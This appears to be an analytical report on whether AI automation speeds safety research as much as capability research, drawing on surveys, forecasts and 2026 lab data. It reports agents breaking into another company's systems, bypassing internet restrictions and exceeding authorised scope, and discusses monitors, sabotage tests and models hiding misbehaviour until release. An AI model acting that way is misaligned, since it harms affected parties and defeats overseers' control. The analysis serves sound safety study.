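None of these figures shows whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. A developer that reports a doubling might have doubled both, or tripled one and barely changed the other. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track the two side by side, and propose several ways of doing it:

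- Companies could test models on safety research tasks as well as capability research tasks, and compare how fast the scores rise. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so someone would have to build many of the safety tasks first.
- They could ask their safety teams and their pre-training teams the same questions at regular intervals, such as how many hours a week AI saves them on coding, designing experiments and reviewing AI-written work. This takes little effort but inherits the problems of self-report.
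- They could assign tasks from both fields at random to people, to AI systems and to people working with AI. This would be the most convincing comparison and the most expensive.

Regular surveys would be the natural place to start, since Anthropic already polls its researchers. People tend to misjudge their own speed-up, but if capability and safety researchers misjudge it by a similar factor, the ratio between their estimates could still be informative. For example, if capability researchers report a speed-up of 8 and safety researchers report 4, and both figures are double the truth, the real speed-ups are 4 and 2, and the ratio is unchanged. The method fails if safety researchers overestimate their speed-up by a larger factor, which could easily happen because their work gives them fewer chances to discover that a result was wrong.

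No developer appears to have published separate estimates of how much AI speeds up capability research and safety research. The closest data is Anthropic's breakdown of its compute for a sample week in July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so safety's true shares may be higher.

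The 12% figure suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers use agents at least as readily as its other staff, but it measures inputs rather than results. Safety research may also need less compute for the same amount of work, since reading a model's answers takes less compute than training a new model. A 6% share could therefore be too little or enough, and only a measure of results would show which.

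Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure whether people can still oversee the research. Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much there is to oversee. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and an automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month. It blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 decisions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

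A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. To help distinguish these, Chan and colleagues propose that researchers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's systems and count how often the monitors catch it. This measures how well the monitors detect instructed sabotage, but not how often an agent would attempt sabotage without instructions. An agent trying to avoid detection for its own reasons might also use other methods.

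Some developers set measurable goals for automating parts of safety work. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a method of red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses) that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. It expects the method to involve a lot of automation. Success is fairly easy to judge in this task, because an attack has worked if it gets a model to give a forbidden answer. A similar goal for overall safety assessments would be much harder to set.

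### The pauses of 2026

Without separate figures for safety work, the best evidence on whether it is keeping up may be what developers did when it fell behind. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned run until late August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that summer and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

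In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

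In these cases, capability research had produced systems before either company had the safeguards to train or release them, even though automated alignment research already existed and Anthropic's agents were closing most of the gap on some benchmarks. The delay of at least two weeks roughly measures how far behind safety work was on that occasion, though it includes ordinary security repairs as well as research.

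The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra can also be read more favourably. OpenAI tested the model for a fairly specific property and held it back when it failed, even though this put the company at some disadvantage. This is how a safety threshold is supposed to work in constrained search. The earlier pauses are less reassuring because the developers acted only after agents had done something they weren't supposed to do.

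The pauses did not stop capability research altogether. METR lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, two of them in August or later. The developers also paused only over problems they had noticed. If a model had behaved well in every test while hiding what it would do after release, the developers would have seen no reason to pause, and outsiders counting pauses would have concluded that safety research was keeping up.

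## Surveys and forecasts: which research is automated first

Interviews and forecasts provide most of the evidence on whether capability research or safety research will be automated first. Most of them cover AI research as a whole, and few people have tried to compare the two fields.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on writing and debugging code. They thought forming hypotheses and analysing results would be harder to automate. They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two predicted that agents would run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might cover half or more of the two participants' current work. Two expected only modest effects, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50%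 an extremely optimistic upper bound.

The optimists' forecasts about coding have been more accurate. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The shared prediction about the order of automation has also held up fairly well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for instance, were much better at engineering than at research judgement.

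Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They guessed that capabilities would advance 2 to 20 times as fast, limited mainly by compute for experiments. They also expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because most of the effort in a small experiment goes into coding it. That could favour safety research, much of which uses small models, but the interviews covered only capability research. The interviewers found all five through their own networks and thought the group best represented researchers who expect fast progress.

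### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The usual reason they gave was that it would make every other AI risk arrive sooner.

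The 80% figure can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, mainly through papers and workshops on related subjects and through recommendations, and those who accepted probably cared about the question more than most. Claude sorted the interviews into categories for the charts, including the one on risk.

The reasons people gave are the more useful part of the interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce plenty of both. If they are right, research will be automated first in fields with a reliable score.

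Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems earlier, so their views deserve some extra weight. But people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Safety researchers elsewhere would then have to work with weaker models.

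### A forecast by area of research

In the most detailed comparison of the two fields, a forecast posted on an online forum, one researcher predicts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast as today before most areas of safety research do. This order could leave safety research far behind. If capability research reached that speed in 2030 and safety research only in 2032, capability research would make twenty years of progress at today's pace during those two years, while safety research might make two.

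The forecaster chose five areas from each field and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. Each rating combines the forecaster's own judgement, which counts for five eighths, with the average of ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. An area's overall score is the weighted average

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the rating on factor $i$ and $w_i$ is that factor's weight. The quality of feedback and freedom from compute limits each have a weight of 2.5. Reliance on engineering rather than new insights has 1.5, and short tasks have 1. Company incentives (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI sabotages the work (0.4) and available training data (0.2) count for much less.

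| Area | Field | Feedback | Freedom from compute limits | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (tools and memory built around a model) | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (training after the first, largest stage) | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
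| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (studying a network's internals) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

In the published ratings, capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, a gap of 1.24. Better feedback adds 1.18 to capability research's lead, but its greater need for compute subtracts 1.05, so the two heaviest factors nearly cancel. Most of the remaining lead comes from more routine engineering (0.38), less risk of sabotage (0.34) and stronger company incentives (0.30).

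The order of the averages is fairly robust to the choice of weights. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to make the averages equal. The ratings are a weaker point, since nobody has checked them against measured speed-ups. The scores also don't correspond to dates, so a gap of 1.24 could mean a few months or many years.

The forecaster spent about a week on the model and asked readers to take its conclusions lightly. The model leaves out the human bottlenecks in a project, how well the work can run in parallel, and the chance that researchers move between fields. An advance in AI might also speed up nearly every area at once, in which case the order would matter less.

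One commenter objected that the model gave too much weight to scheming, since there is a good chance that the AI systems involved won't scheme. The forecaster halved that weight and replied that even removing the factor would not change the result. This is correct, as capability research would still lead by about 0.9 points.

The same commenter argued that capability research will become harder to score. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether its successor is better may take weeks. Researchers will then need faster tests or proxies. Safety researchers already rely on proxies, many of which need only short tasks. The objection is good but applies less to efficiency research, where the model's abilities stay fixed, and to pre-training, where researchers already have a convenient proxy: how well a model predicts text. In the forecaster's model, capability research would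 have to lose its entire feedback advantage before the two averages were about equal.

Another commenter proposed a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. For example, a thousand examples of an AI inserting a security flaw could help train monitors even if each flaw would fool only amateurs, whereas a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are of little use. The forecaster agreed that this factor favours AI control, which is safety research, and data generation, which is capability research.

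### Which parts of safety work come first

Each of these areas includes both routine and difficult work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research by the kind of task instead. Five properties determine how soon AI can automate a task: whether people can check the output cheaply, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for such work, and how many fields of knowledge it combines. These tend to go together, which gives four categories:

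- Specified technical work includes running a known experiment or implementing a published method. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6–12 months.
- Open-ended technical work includes designing a new test or extending a method to a new setting. By mid-2027, agents might work on such tasks for about a week without help, though they would not complete a full research cycle.
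- Formalisation turns a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it. AI might make this work about twice as fast, with no larger change before autumn 2027.
- Strategic judgement includes deciding which research directions matter and how far to trust a model. Africa expects AI to automate this last.

Formalisation is close to writing a specification, and Africa considers it the main bottleneck in alignment research. This bottleneck can greatly limit the overall speed-up from AI. If AI did all the technical work instantly and doubled the speed of formalisation and judgement, research would become at least ten times faster only if those two tasks take up no more than a fifth of researchers' time today.

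The evidence for the first two categories comes largely from benchmarks and conversations with people at AI companies. For formalisation, Africa says there is little quantitative evidence, so the forecast of a twofold gain is little more than an informed guess. The forecast would be too low if someone found a good way to check proposed formalisations, such as a tool that quickly derived testable predictions from them.

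In the personal post *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, recommends starting with what AI can already do. He distinguishes automating a pipeline, in which people design a procedure and AI carries it out, from automating research, in which AI also has to find new ideas. He thought current systems were ready for many safety pipelines but was much more sceptical about automating research.

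One of his examples is a pipeline for choosing an AI monitor. Before a new model is ready, people prepare tests of whether it underperforms on purpose, would collude with the model it monitors, or is badly misaligned. If it passes, they can plug it straight into existing monitoring and attack-testing procedures, so safety work improves as soon as the model does. People also avoid relying on a vague instruction to "solve alignment", which would give them a plan they couldn't judge, written by a system they had no reason to trust.

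Hobbhahn's distinction is less sharp than it was, because agents in Anthropic's ten-failure study proposed their own training methods rather than only carrying out a fixed procedure. But people had supplied the failures and the benchmarks, which Hobbhahn recommends preparing in advance. He also suggests writing detailed research proposals now, since AI systems may soon be able to carry them out faster than people can write them.

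### Dated forecasts

Forecasts of "automated AI research" vary partly because they refer to different events. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, collects several, including predictions from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and a simple statistical model from METR. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave one forecast for an early demonstration, in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), and another, which Lermen quotes, for research without people.

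Other forecasts come from surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
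|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has a "true automated researcher" (a target) | March 2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | One generation of AI builds the next by itself | Perhaps 1–2 years away |
| Clark, May 2026 | A model trains its successor from start to finish, at least below the frontier | Within a year or two |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 |
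| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI carries out research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if trends continue |
| AI Futures Project | AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast | December 2031 |
| METR's simple model, February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, August 2025 | AI progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
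| Grace and colleagues, as Owen reports them | AI can do every task of an AI researcher | Even chance by 2044 |

None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. The company forecasts come from people whose firms are working to achieve what they predict. The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it isn't a fully independent check on those forecasts because Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are also authors.

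Their mid-2028 date depends heavily on how fast METR's time horizons grow. Africa started from a horizon of about 14.5 hours in March 2026, which may have been too high, and considered three doubling times. By mid-2028, the horizon would reach about six weeks of full-time work if it doubles every 210 days, eight months if it doubles every 129 days, and nearly five years if it doubles every 90 days. Even an eight-month horizon would mean success on only half of tasks that long, most of which are easier to score than open-ended research.

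In the 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, AI progress counts as three times as fast if effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Lermen cites recent estimates that AI hardware doubles every seven months and the efficiency of algorithms every eight. If hardware kept to that rate, algorithms would have to improve more than five times as fast to triple the overall pace. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's target without AI progress meeting this demanding standard.

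The survey also asked participants what would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median would stay almost the same at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would rise from 8% to 18%. Outperforming people on day-long engineering tasks would change little, because many forecasters already expected it by 2027. These numbers are only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

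If full automation did arrive, people might have little time to correct a lag in safety research. Chan and colleagues estimate that capability research could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. They assume that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and that no other bottleneck appears:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

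A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, roughly as long as a careful human review of one large safety study might take. But the estimate uses central values for returns to research, which come from three fields. In two of those fields, the uncertainty range includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

### Proposals in case safety research lags

In a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and colleagues examine three claims behind this request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. They find some empirical support for the first claim.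 The other two rest more on qualitative arguments, but Fist and colleagues think the risks are serious enough to justify preparing now.

They also point out that the letter doesn't define pacing, and propose a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would move compute and staff from the risky work to alternatives such as spreading existing AI more widely, research on making AI models safer, or strengthening society's defences. AI could still advance much faster than it does today, as long as jumps in capability did not come every day.

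Compute and money do not guarantee faster safety research, because the areas in the tenfold forecast that need the least compute also have poor feedback. Moving capability researchers to safety work might help more, if they could formalise questions and build evaluations.

Another proposal is to give safety researchers first use of each new model. Hobbhahn wants teams working on defence to get access before others, and the forum forecaster suggests that a company might use a new model only for safety research for its first month. That month would yield ten months of progress at the old pace if the model made safety research ten times as fast, but less than seven weeks' worth if the speedup were only 1.6 times, as in the earlier invented example. A head start therefore helps most where safety work is already easy to automate. The developers also need to be confident that the model won't sabotage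 the work.

There are serious arguments against slowing down. Fist and colleagues note that more advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new medical treatments, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company but a favoured one. A company or country that slowed down alone might fall behind, which is why both groups want better ways to verify international agreements. These arguments are strong against a broad, indefinite slowdown but weaker against temporary limits that apply only after a specified danger appears, although such limits would still delay some benefits.

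A conditional limit needs a measurable threshold, and several of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone could write a good one. One argued that the more concrete a threshold becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to represent. Others thought a threshold would be very hard to verify, or that a limit would block useful work if it came early and be useless if it came late. Several preferred mandatory reporting, so that governments could respond as evidence came in.

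Goodhart's law makes the first objection especially serious. Suppose a rule let AI "lead" at most 50% of a company's research. A company near the limit could have employees approve each step with a click, which would lower the official share without making the research slower or safer.
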